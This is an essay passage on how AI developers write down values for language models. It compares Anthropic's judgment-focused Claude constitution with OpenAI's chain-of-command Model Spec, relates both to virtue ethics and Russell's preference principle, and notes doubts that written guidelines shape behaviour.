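The philosopher Jakob Stenseke observed that many writers had recommended virtue ethics for machines, but hardly any technical work had tried to implement it. Language models have made the idea more practical because developers can describe a character in ordinary words and train a model to behave accordingly. The AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude on January 21, 2026, explaining the values and behavior it wants Claude to have (Fortune, 2026).

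Anthropic previously used a list of separate principles. It says it changed its approach because a model needs to understand the reasons for its principles to apply them in new situations. The constitution generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. But Anthropic considers rules useful when mistakes would cause serious harm, when a model's judgment may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

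*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cares less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about its ethical practice. The company hopes that people from many moral traditions would recognize Claude's conduct as sensible. The legal publication Lawfare describes the constitution as Aristotelian to its core. That fits its emphasis on judgment, but the constitution also contains hard constraints and prioritizes safety in case the attempt to instill good values fails.

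OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies more on authority. When instructions conflict, a chain of command ranks OpenAI's above developers', and developers' above users'. Other principles set boundaries and defaults. The Model Spec also says that the company intends to optimize responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't help them.

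Neither company tells its models to maximize the total satisfaction of human preferences. OpenAI's commitment to users' benefit comes closest, but it concerns the people using the product, and the chain of command limits what they can ask for. Both documents show that developers can give detailed instructions to widely used AI systems without adopting Russell's first principle. They do not refute that principle, because a utilitarian could approve of them as decision procedures that produce good results.

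Edelman and colleagues doubt that written values are enough. A model told only to be helpful could respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the material. Anthropic partly addresses this concern by giving its reasons, since a model told why learning matters has grounds to explain the material. The published guidelines cannot show whether training makes the model act on those reasons.
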